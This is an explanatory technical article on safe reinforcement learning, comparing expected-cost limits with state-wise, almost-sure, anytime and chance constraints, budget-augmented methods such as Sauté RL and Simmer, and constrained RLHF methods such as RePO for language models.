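# State-wise safety constraints and state-dependent Lagrange multipliers in reinforcement learning

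## What does a limit on expected total cost leave unprotected?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on the harm that the agent may do. Most methods add up the harm over a whole run, average it over many runs, and require that average to stay below a threshold. A state-wise constraint is stricter because it applies a safety condition separately to each state in a specified set, so good behaviour in one state cannot make up for danger in another.

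Researchers commonly enforce a safety limit by putting a weight on violations, called a Lagrange multiplier. A limit on expected total cost needs only one multiplier, while a limit at every state needs one for each state, usually computed by a neural network. Whether this added complexity is justified depends on which violations a limit on expected total cost would still allow.

### States, policies and values

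*Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) describes a basic loop in which, at every time step, an agent observes its state, performs an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. For a mobile robot, the state might include its position, its speed and the distance to nearby obstacles, and the action might be a motor command. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and one run from start to finish is an episode. The mathematical model is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

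Rewards arrive over time, so the agent needs a way to add them up. The usual sum is the discounted return,

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of its face value. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows π. Averaging it over the possible start states gives the policy a single score, $J_r(\pi)$, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest score.

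Large problems have too many states to store a value for each one, so neural networks approximate both the policy and its value. Actor-critic learning uses one network, the actor, for the policy and another, the critic, to estimate the return that follows an action. Each update moves the critic's estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and shifts the actor towards actions with high estimates. Many of these algorithms also store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. These samples are less correlated than consecutive steps, and each stored step can be used in many updates.

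*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) points out that an agent that learns without a model or a replay buffer has to keep running into unsafe events to learn about them.

In safe reinforcement learning, the environment returns both a reward and a cost, which measures how unsafe the step was, at each step. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues released, the cost is normally 1 if the robot has just done something unsafe, such as entering a hazardous area or touching a fragile object, and 0 otherwise.

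Ray and colleagues gave two reasons not to simply subtract a fixed penalty from the reward. First, a designer cannot work out the right penalty from the safety requirement before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does not account for safety during training, even if the final policy is safe. They also observed that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer, and a threshold expresses this directly.

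### One constraint and one multiplier

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which researchers usually trace to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject. It asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit d:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

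Here $c_t$ is the cost at step t, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the trajectories that π can produce, and d is the limit. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists three quantities that d can limit: the total cost until the task is complete, the discounted cost, or the average cost.

To solve the problem, most algorithms fold the constraint into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian,

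$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, a single number for the whole problem. Suppose that for each policy we pick the λ that makes L as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough λ pushes L down without end. If the policy respects the limit, the best we can do is λ = 0, which leaves $J_r(\pi)$ untouched. So maximising this worst case over policies gives the same answer as the constrained problem.

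In practice the algorithm alternates between two updates.

1. With λ fixed, improve the policy on $J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)$. The term λd does not depend on the policy and drops out.
2. With the policy fixed, move the multiplier by a step size η times the excess cost, and stop at zero:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The second update is called dual ascent, a name from textbooks that write the problem as a minimisation, where the multiplier climbs the dual objective. Suppose the limit is 25 and the step size is 0.01. If recent episodes have an average cost of 60, λ rises by 0.35 and unsafe steps are penalised more heavily. If the average cost then drops to 15, λ falls by 0.10. When the process settles, either the cost is at the limit or λ is zero because the policy meets the limit without a penalty. Before then, λ often overshoots and the cost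 swings above and below the limit.

Much of the appeal of limiting expected total cost is that the problem is convenient to solve. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) notes that when reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of a weighted sum of the two is the weighted sum of their values. The policy update is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$, and any existing algorithm can handle it.

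The method also comes close to meeting its cost limit on average. Ray and colleagues added a scalar multiplier to two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and trained them on 18 Safety Gym tasks with three random seeds each. They set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode and compared the results with unconstrained PPO. The Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO ended with an average excess over the limit of only 2.6 and 1.8 percent of unconstrained PPO's, but they reached only about a quarter and a third of its return. Constrained Policy Optimization, a rival method that recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update, kept 78 percent of the return but also 59 percent of the excess. These are old baselines that Ray and colleagues tuned by hand, but the formulation is still in use. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same CMDP and the same single multiplier.

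### The average over start states

What exactly did those agents learn to keep below 25? The quantity $J_c(\pi)$ has an inner and an outer part. The inner part is the cost value function, $V_c^\pi(s)$, which is the expected discounted total cost from a given state s. The outer part averages that function over start states:

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V_c^\pi(s_0)\big]$$

So the constraint mixes costs twice, once across start states and once across the steps of a run.

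Suppose there are ten equally likely start states and the limit is 10. The policy incurs no cost from nine of them and a cost of 100 from the tenth. The average is (9 × 0 + 100) / 10 = 10, which meets the limit. The excess in the multiplier update is 10 − 10 = 0, so λ does not change, and the algorithm does not increase the penalty on cost from the tenth state.

A second policy that incurs a cost of 10 from every start has the same average, so the CMDP permits both policies and the choice between them depends only on reward. Training with a single λ also tends to concentrate the remaining danger in the states where safety requires giving up the most reward. This happens because λ penalizes a unit of cost equally wherever it occurs, so training first removes cost where avoiding it sacrifices the least reward.

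Since costs are never negative, a start state with probability p can have an expected cost of up to d/p without breaking the limit on its own. With d = 10, that is 100 for a state with probability one in ten and 10,000 for one in a thousand, so the policy may be more dangerous in rarer situations. The guarantee also depends on the mix of start states. If the one-in-ten state turns up half the time after deployment, the policy in the example has an average cost of 50.

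*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) calls two consequences "fatal flaws": any particular state may be unsafe as long as the average is acceptable, and the average doesn't show which states are unsafe. An engineer who knew that the tenth start was the bad one could exclude it, but the figure of 10 doesn't identify it.

Chance has the same effect as the start state. Even from one fixed start, a slippery floor or a random action can make some runs harmless and others disastrous, and the expectation averages them. *SteinGate* (2026) objects that a policy can meet an expected-cost limit by balancing rare catastrophes against many safe runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which itself adopts the expected-cost constraint, states that the constraint does not guarantee that every trajectory stays within the limit, and that in practice the expectation can only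 be estimated from a finite number of runs. Such estimates are least reliable for rare dangers. If one run in a thousand starts in a lethal state, a test of 100 runs has about a 90 percent chance of including no such run.

A natural fix is to limit the bad tail of the cost distribution instead of its mean. Some researchers require that the total cost stay under the limit with a given probability, or limit the average cost of the worst few percent of runs. These constraints are stricter and often worth having, but they still pool runs from all the start states. The ten-state example satisfies a requirement that 90 percent of runs cost no more than 10. It violates a limit of 10 on the average cost of the worst tenth of runs, because that average is 100. But if only one run in a thousand began in the bad state, the average would fall to 1 and the limit would be met. Ma and colleagues object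 more generally that percentile constraints still combine trajectories from all the start states, so a particular state can remain unsafe.

### The sum over time

Even with a single start state and no randomness, the second kind of mixing remains. Safety Gym's limit allows 25 unsafe steps in 1,000. One robot might clip the edge of a hazard every fortieth step, while another might sit in the middle of a hazard for 25 steps in a row and stay safe for the other 975. Both have a total cost of 25, so both meet the limit. If the cost measured contact force instead of counting unsafe steps, a third robot could reach the limit with a single impact of size 25.

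*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a policy can keep its expected total cost within budget and still take isolated unsafe actions.

Discounting makes matters worse because it gives less weight to later costs. With γ = 0.99, an agent that is safe for 500 steps and then incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total cost of about 0.66, which satisfies a limit of 1. Discounting distant rewards is sensible, but it is much harder to justify treating an injury as less serious because it happens later.

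Setting the limit to zero would in theory close both gaps, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are zero in practically every run. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, found this unworkable for algorithms that handle the total directly. With a limit close to zero, the agent often either fails to improve or ends up with a cost above the limit, and in an episode of thousands of steps it is hard to identify which actions caused the cost.

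The multiplier update is part of the problem. With d = 0, the excess is never negative, so λ can rise but never fall. If the start states include some where a violation is unavoidable, such as a car already too close and moving too fast to stop in time, no policy can bring the expected cost to zero, and λ grows without bound. Because there is only one λ, the growing penalty applies in every state, including those where the agent was already safe enough and could have been earning reward.

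### When a budget is the right limit

A limit on expected total cost is suitable when the total amount of harm is what matters. Zhang and colleagues give energy consumption and the over-use of resources as examples, and Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider it natural to use the cost of a whole trajectory in robot motion planning and resource allocation. Other examples are wear on a gearbox and any process with a tolerated error rate, such as a sorting machine that may misroute one parcel in a thousand. In all these cases, ten units of harm at once do about as much damage as one unit on ten occasions. Ray and colleagues relied on this idea when they measured safety by cost per step over the whole of training, arguing that equal sums of cost typically correspond to equal risk.

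In such cases, a limit on each step would be too strict. A delivery robot may need a burst of power to climb a ramp, and a cap on power at every step could prevent the climb even if the robot would have finished its round with energy to spare.

A small enough budget also limits the probability that an individual episode is unsafe. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is no greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. An undiscounted budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode therefore guarantees that at most 1 percent of episodes contain an unsafe step. For a budget of 25, the inequality gives no useful bound because no probability exceeds 1.

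A limit on expected total cost fails where harm does not add up over time. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) give two examples in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*. An autonomous car must avoid collision at every moment, and whether it does depends on its current state, not its past record. A robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. If it lets go too early, the glass breaks, however many times the robot has released one safely before.

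Giving collisions a high cost to reflect their severity can make the limit stricter, but the limit still applies only to the average over all starts. If a collision costs 1,000 and ends the episode, a limit of 25 allows a collision in at most 2.5 percent of episodes. A smaller limit might be a reasonable target for the operator of a large fleet, since no real machine has a failure rate of zero. But a policy that always crashes from one start in forty and never from the others meets the limit of 25, just as a policy that crashes with a probability of 2.5 percent from every start does.

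The same machine often needs both kinds of limit. A limit on the total energy a drone uses over a day's flights is a budget. The drone's minimum battery level has to hold throughout every flight, because a drone that runs out of power in the air will fall, even if it used little energy the day before. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* lists minimum battery level among its safety considerations.

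## What can "safe in every state" mean?

Researchers formalize rules such as "a drone's battery must last throughout every flight" in several ways, which do not all permit the same policies. The limit in a CMDP applies to a total that combines costs across start states, random outcomes and time. Each stricter condition removes only part of this aggregation, so two papers can both claim state-wise safety and mean quite different things. Wachi and colleagues review seven common formulations. Five conditions, some from their list and some from elsewhere, are particularly easy to confuse.

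### Five conditions

1. Expected cost from each start state. Ma and colleagues require $V_c^\pi(s) \le d$ for every start state s from which at least one policy can meet the limit.

2. A limit on every step. In the state-wise CMDP of Zhao and colleagues, $c_t \le w$ must hold at every step of every trajectory that the policy can produce, where w is a fixed limit. This is an instantaneous constraint.

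3. An almost-sure budget. The total cost of a run must stay within the budget with probability one, and not just on average:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le d\Big] = 1$$

4. An anytime budget. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the running total to stay within a budget B at every moment, again with probability one:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le B \ \text{ for every } k\Big] = 1$$

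5. A joint chance constraint. The probability that a run enters an unsafe state at any point must be at most ε. The word "joint" means that the limit covers all the steps of a run together.

The limit on expected cost from each start state removes the average over start states, but harmless runs from a given start can still make up for disastrous ones, and the agent can still bunch its unsafe steps together. The two budgets also remove the average over chance, but they still add up costs over time. Only the limit on every step removes both averages and the sum over time. A joint chance constraint limits the fraction of runs in which anything goes wrong to ε, regardless of how costs add up.

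A joint chance constraint is state-wise only if it holds from each start state separately. The version that Wachi and colleagues review pools all the start states, as other limits on the probability of harm do. Any of the five conditions can apply to the finished policy alone or to every policy the agent tries during training.

### Which condition implies which

The table lists the implications that hold, with a case in which the reverse fails.

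| A policy that satisfies | also satisfies | provided that | The reverse fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| cost at most w on every step | an almost-sure budget of w/(1 − γ) | the budget discounts costs by γ | a single step uses up the whole budget |
| an almost-sure budget of d | expected cost at most d from each start state | both use the same discount and each start has a positive probability | a coin toss decides between a total of 0 and a total of 2d |
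| expected cost at most d from each start state | the CMDP limit d, averaged over start states | every start state is feasible | nine equally likely starts cost 0, a tenth costs 100, and d = 10 |
| an anytime budget of B | an undiscounted almost-sure budget of B | the run has a fixed length | some costs are negative and arrive too late |
| cost at most w on every step | a joint chance constraint with any ε | "unsafe" means a cost above w | ε = 0.01 and one run in a hundred ends in a crash |
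| at most ε expected unsafe steps per run | a joint chance constraint with the same ε | the count is undiscounted | ε = 0.01 and one run in a hundred is unsafe on all of its 1,000 steps |

Ma and colleagues proved that their condition implies the CMDP limit when every start state is feasible. The implication can fail when some start states are infeasible. Suppose that the limit is d = 10 and that half of the start states have a cost of 100 under any policy, while the other half have a cost of 0. The condition exempts the infeasible states, so a policy can satisfy it with an average cost of 50.

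An anytime budget can differ from a budget that applies only at the end when some costs are negative. In McMahan and Zhu's example of a car, the cost is the fuel burned, the budget is the tank's capacity, and refuelling is a negative cost. A car with a 50-litre tank might have a route that burns 60 litres before reaching a station that supplies 40. The final total would be 20 litres, well within the budget, but the car would run out of fuel before reaching the station. If costs are never negative, the running total cannot fall, so the two conditions are the same.

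A limit on expected cost can hold from a start state even when some runs far exceed it. McMahan and Zhu demonstrate this with a problem that has one state and two steps that matter. The first step costs either B or nothing, with equal probability. At the second step, the agent can incur a cost of B for a large reward or decline. An agent that accepts half the time has an expected cost of B/2 + B/2 = B, which meets a limit of B, but one run in four costs 2B. If the first step instead costs 50B with a probability of 1 percent and nothing otherwise, its expected cost is still B/2, so the same policy still meets the limit, but one run in 200 costs 51B.

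If costs are never negative, the expected-cost limit gives some protection against very costly runs. By Markov's inequality, at most one run in k can cost k times the limit or more, so with a limit of 10, at most a tenth of the runs from any start can cost 100 or more. A limit on the probability of exceeding a budget gives no such protection. As McMahan and Zhu point out, the rare overshoot can be any size, and once the agent has exceeded the budget, it has no reason to avoid further costs.

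Budgets are closely related to limits on single steps. Wachi and colleagues define the remaining budget at each step and prove that, for non-negative costs, a run stays within its budget if and only if no step costs more than the remaining budget. For example, ignoring discounting, if the budget is 10 and the agent has used 7, the next step may cost up to 3. They use this result to rewrite an almost-sure budget as a limit on the cost of every step, and an expected budget as a limit on the expected cost of every step. Algorithms that track the remaining budget rely on the same equivalence.

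However, these limits depend on the cost the agent has already incurred or, in the expected version, on the policy itself, so they can't be fixed in advance. For example, suppose a run has two steps and an undiscounted budget of 1. The agent may incur a cost of 1 on either step, so a fixed schedule of limits would have to allow a cost of 1 on each, and would therefore also allow a total of 2.

### Converting a violation rate into a limit

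How strict is a per-state limit on expected cost? Suppose that the cost is 1 on an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, and that every step is unsafe with probability p. The expected discounted total is then

$$p + \gamma p + \gamma^2 p + \dots = \frac{p}{1-\gamma}$$

so a limit of d = rate/(1 − γ) tolerates that rate of violations forever. With γ = 0.99, the divisor is 0.01 and a limit of 10 corresponds to a rate of 10 percent. An agent could spend one step in ten inside a hazard, whatever state it started from, and still satisfy the constraint. The constraint is state-wise because it holds in each state separately, but nobody would call it a hard limit.

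Allowing one unsafe step in a thousand would require a limit of 0.1. Safety Gym allows 25 unsafe steps in 1,000, a rate of 2.5 percent, which corresponds to a limit of 2.5. These figures depend on the discount factor, so a reader can learn very little from a limit quoted without it. With γ = 0.999, for example, a limit of 10 allows a rate of only 1 percent.

A limit of 10 permits other patterns besides a steady rate of violations. If the limit covers only start states, as in Ma and colleagues' definition, it also allows violations that start late and never stop, because discounting shrinks their cost as measured from the start. Applying the limit to every state the agent visits rules these out, since the state where they begin would have an expected cost of 100. A claim of state-wise safety therefore needs to specify which states the limit covers.

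When the cost can only be 0 or 1, a limit w on the cost of every step either forbids all unsafe steps (w below 1) or forbids nothing (w of 1 or more). Intermediate limits make sense only for a graded cost such as speed or contact force.

Constraints also differ in whether the agent can check them before it acts. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call an instantaneous constraint explicit if a formula can determine whether an action satisfies it. They call it implicit if the system is too complex for such a formula and the agent has to learn to predict whether the action satisfies it. A cap on motor power is explicit, while a rule that a walking robot must not lose its balance is usually implicit.

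### From risk per step to risk per run

Some methods limit the probability of a violation at the next step, given the current state. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, contrast this stagewise chance constraint with the joint kind, and the two can be far apart. Suppose that each step has a violation probability of 0.001, independently of the others. Over 1,000 steps the expected number of violations is one, and the probability of at least one is

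$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

If a policy has a 99.9 percent chance of being safe at each step, independently of the other steps, it has about a 63 percent chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps. Over 10,000 steps, a violation is almost certain.

The traditional way to turn a joint constraint into stagewise ones is to use Boole's inequality, by which the probability of at least one violation is no greater than the sum of the probabilities at each step. To keep the risk of a 1,000-step run to at most 5 percent, a designer can limit the risk at each step to 0.005 percent. Wachi and colleagues use the same inequality to bound the probability of an unsafe episode. Their bound shows that a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps is a conservative approximation of the joint constraint. It never permits a policy that violates the joint constraint, but it may also reject some that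 satisfy it.

How conservative it is depends on whether violations cluster. If they are independent, a risk of 0.00005 per step gives a risk of about 4.9 percent per run, which is almost as much as the requirement allows. If every violation instead lasts for 100 steps, as it might for a robot that gets stuck in a hazard, the same risk per step means that only about one run in 2,000 contains a violation, which is a hundredth of what the requirement allows.

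Cordiano and colleagues avoid the inequality by counting only the first violation. They add a memory bit to the state to record whether the run has been safe so far, and assign a cost of 1 to the step where that bit changes. Since a run can incur this cost only once, its expected total is exactly the probability of a violation. The joint chance constraint therefore becomes a limit on expected total cost in a larger state space, and a single Lagrange multiplier is enough to enforce it from a given start. The memory bit also helps the policy, because the best action can depend on whether a violation has already happened.

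Another drawback of tolerating some probability of failure is that the agent may fail deliberately. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single decision. One action takes no effort but always fails. The other takes one unit of effort and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 25 percent, the policy that uses the least effort chooses the second action only half the time, even though always choosing it would double the success rate. Applying the constraint to each start state separately would not help, because the example has only one.

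Schmid and colleagues accept this trade-off where violations are mild and reversible, such as an office getting slightly too warm. They reject it for an airline, because the fuel saved by crashing an aircraft is irrelevant. They propose minimising quantities such as fuel use or control effort over the safe runs only. In 1,000 simulated trips by a delivery robot with a required success probability of 0.6, this reduced the average control effort on successful trips from 21.8 to 19.7. The new objective can increase these quantities on failed runs, which is harmless only if they do not matter there.

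### A limit of exactly zero

Most of these distinctions disappear when costs are never negative and the limit is zero. If the expected total cost from a start state is zero, then with probability one, every step of a run from that state has zero cost. The running total stays at zero, which satisfies both budgets, and no step exceeds the limit.

All five conditions therefore permit the same policies if every start state is feasible and the joint chance constraint uses ε = 0 and treats any positive cost as unsafe. Even the CMDP's average over start states imposes the same requirement on every start state with positive probability. McMahan and Zhu describe avoiding dangerous states as a special case of both anytime and expected-cost constraints, with a 0/1 cost and a budget of zero.

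Random dynamics can make a limit of zero unattainable. Suppose a drone hovers near a wall in gusts that follow a normal distribution, which has no largest value. Every action leaves some tiny probability that the next gust will push the drone into the wall. Every policy therefore has a positive expected cost, so no state is feasible. An engineer can assume that gusts never exceed some maximum strength, but the safety guarantee then depends on that assumption.

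The alternative is to tolerate a small probability of failure, ε. This often suffices for a run of limited length, but over an unlimited run even a positive ε may be impossible to guarantee. If the risk at each step never falls below some fixed positive level, a violation will eventually happen. Cordiano and colleagues show that the probability of a first violation at step t must shrink fast enough that the sum over all steps stays within ε. This is possible even with unbounded disturbances, for instance if they are proportional to the system's distance from its target and the controller keeps reducing that distance. A drone hovering in constant gusty wind does not meet this condition.

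### Prompts as start states

The same definitions apply to a language model. The prompt is the start state, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the complete answer is the trajectory. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the model on scores from a second model, which has learned from human judgements. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies a version with two scores, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm. An answer counts as safe if its cost is zero or less. The usual constraint, from a 2023 method called Safe RLHF, requires only that the average cost over all prompts and answers be zero or less.

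Although the limit is zero, the definitions differ here because these costs can be negative. Peng and colleagues give an example with two prompts, where one answer has a cost of −10 and the other a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint even though one of its answers is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation", where a very cautious answer to a harmless question can offset a harmful answer to another question.

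Limiting the average cost for each prompt separately, the counterpart of Ma and colleagues' condition, would rule out the unsafe answer in this example. But safe answers to a prompt could still offset unsafe answers to the same prompt. If a model's answers to one prompt have a cost of −10 half the time and 5 the other half, the average for that prompt is again −2.5. Peng and colleagues therefore require every answer the model can give to every prompt in the dataset to be safe.

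To enforce this, their method, RePO, replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging. The two costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, and their average is 2.5, so the violation is no longer hidden. Because the new costs are never negative, an average of zero guarantees that practically every answer is safe. RePO trains the model only for helpfulness on prompts where its answer was safe, and adds a penalty for harm where the answer was unsafe. The weight of that penalty is the same for all prompts. It can never fall, so Peng and colleagues cap it, and they stress that it is not a Lagrange multiplier in the usual sense.

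The experiments used Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, two small models that are now old. The table gives the results for Alpaca-7B, including those of SACPO, another method that constrains the average.

| Alpaca-7B | Average cost | Safe answers, learned cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
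| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |

The Safe RLHF model's average cost was well below the limit, but more than 9 percent of its answers were unsafe according to the cost model. RePO reduced that share to about 4 percent and slightly increased the average helpfulness score, which fell with the other two methods. On Llama3.2-3B, 91.5 percent of RePO's answers were safe, compared with 76.7 percent of Safe RLHF's. The cost model's figures probably overstate RePO's safety, since Peng and colleagues used cost models from the same family for training and testing. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe. RePO improved on the averaged constraint but fell far short of its own definition of safety.

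*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) deliberately enforces safety in expectation, arguing that a constraint on every sample would lead to "brittle max-violation optimization", in which the worst answer dominates training. Its penalty also replaces negative values with zero, but only after averaging. In the two-prompt example the average is −2.5, so the penalty is zero even though one answer is unsafe. This objection to per-sample constraints applies less to RePO, which averages the violations over a batch instead of looking for the worst one.

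The averaged constraint is still the usual choice. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes it as a relaxation that many earlier methods adopted, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the standard objective for constrained RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies a safety constraint during generation, without retraining the model. The method estimates one multiplier from a small calibration set, so a unit of harm carries the same penalty for every prompt. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) considers chance constraints for fine-tuning language models.

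## How can a cost budget be turned into a limit at every step?

When costs are never negative, a run stays within its budget exactly when no step costs more than the budget that remains. To follow this rule, the agent needs the total cost accumulated so far, which the state in most problems doesn't include. The most direct remedy is to add it to the state. Other methods keep the original state and look for a condition at each state strict enough to keep the total within the budget.

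### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add a single number z to the state, the budget that the agent has left. It starts at the full budget d, and after every step the agent subtracts the cost and divides by the discount factor for costs:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

The division accounts for discounting, which makes later costs count for less, so the same balance can cover more of them. The enlarged problem is still a Markov decision process because the next balance depends only on the current balance and the latest cost.

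The constraint then moves into the reward. The agent receives its normal reward while the balance is zero or more, and a penalty n on every step once the balance is negative:

$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0 \\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

The table follows a short run with a budget of 10.

| Step | Cost | Balance afterwards, γ = 1 | Balance afterwards, γ = 0.9 |
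|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 7.78 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.66 |
| 4 | 5 | −2 | −0.37 |

At step 4, the agent could have incurred a cost of up to 3 without discounting, or 4.66 with it, and stayed within budget. It incurs a cost of 5, which exceeds both limits. Since costs are never negative, the balance stays negative and the agent receives the penalty at every later step. The agent still receives the normal reward for the step that exceeds the budget, because the penalty depends on the balance before the step. In a run of fixed length, exceeding the budget on the last step therefore brings no penalty unless the programmer also checks the final balance.

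All of this changes only the environment. Sootla and colleagues implemented it as a wrapper around the simulator, so any standard algorithm can be used for training, with no multiplier to update. Other researchers have given the policy a Lagrange multiplier as an extra input, but Sootla and colleagues consider the remaining budget a more intuitive indicator of risk during an episode.

### What the penalty guarantees

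With an infinite penalty, a policy with any chance of exceeding the budget scores minus infinity. So if some policy has a finite score, the best policy stays within the budget with probability one and earns at least as much reward as any other policy that does so. This holds for every start state with positive probability. But if exceeding the budget is unavoidable from even one such state, every policy scores minus infinity, and the objective can't be used to rank them.

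A learning algorithm can't work with infinite numbers, so in practice n is finite. Sootla and colleagues proved, under mild continuity conditions, that the best policy for a finite n depends only on the state and the balance, and that the optimal value approaches that of the ideal problem as n grows. But with a finite n, the best policy may still risk exceeding the budget. Suppose n is 200 and 100 steps remain. Ignoring discounting, exceeding the budget now would bring a total penalty of about 20,000. A shortcut that earns one extra unit of reward is then worth taking whenever the chance of exceeding the budget is below about 1 in 20,000. A finite n therefore has the same weakness as a fixed penalty, though in a milder form. A learned policy also adds errors, since a neural network only approximates the best action at each balance.

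### How well it worked

Sootla and colleagues first added the wrapper to three standard algorithms, PPO, TRPO and SAC, on a task in which the agent swings up a pendulum without spending too long near an unsafe angle. With a budget of 30, every trajectory they tested stayed within the limit, whereas the Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms and Constrained Policy Optimization each exceeded it on some trajectories. They describe the policies as safe with probability one, but their tests don't establish that. They trained with five random seeds and tested on 100 trajectories. Even if they tested 100 trajectories per seed, 500 trajectories without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of 0.6 percent.

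On a task with two linked pendulums, the Lagrangian version of TRPO and Constrained Policy Optimization met the cost limit of 40 when averaged over start states. However, the costs of individual runs varied widely because both methods learned to favour task performance from some start states and safety from others. The version with the wrapper had the best overall results.

Sootla and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Without the penalty, the agent behaved like one trained with no constraint. When they removed the balance from the state instead, the agent became too cautious, and its costs fell far below the budget while its task performance dropped. This was presumably because it had to allow for having already used most of the budget. Removing the balance mattered much less on the single pendulum, because every run started from nearly the same position and the balance at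 a given time was always similar.

On the double pendulum, raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with extreme costs, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased the number again. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems caused by combining such large penalties with ordinary task costs of between 0 and 1 per step. A very large penalty can therefore make the trained agent less safe, even though it brings the method closer to its theoretical guarantee.

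Because the budget is the starting value of z, an operator can change it after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, although a few runs exceeded the budget. Drawing the budget at random between 5 and 100 during training improved safety.

Safety Gym was harder, and a few runs still exceeded the budget of 20. Most runs earned as much reward as Lagrangian TRPO, but a handful in which the agent put safety ahead of the task lowered the average. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training, and each additional constraint adds a number to the state.

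### Changing the budget during training

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) presents Simmer, a method for reducing violations during training. It starts with a strict budget and gradually raises it to its target. The researchers had noticed that a lower budget usually led to a smaller burst of unsafe behaviour early in training.

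One version uses a PI controller, a standard engineering tool that responds to both the latest error and the sum of recent errors. The error is the scheduled budget minus the observed cost. In the experiments, the controller multiplied the latest error by 0.01 and the sum by 0.005. If the schedule says 20 and the first batch of runs has a cost of 12, the error is 8 and the budget rises by 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12. If the first batch has a cost of 30 instead, the budget falls by 0.15. Another version uses Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, to decide whether to raise, lower or keep the budget. It needs less advance planning, but the PI controller did better in the pendulum experiments. With both versions, fewer trajectories broke the limit than with a fixed budget.

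Neither version eliminated the initial burst of violations, which Sootla and colleagues regard as inevitable for an agent that starts with no model of its surroundings. On six Safety Gym tasks, they raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 and combined Simmer with a Lagrangian method that adjusts its multiplier with a similar controller. Returns were about the same as without Simmer, and the cost per step over all of training was generally lower. Simmer needs more training data, however, because the agent in effect learns a series of policies.

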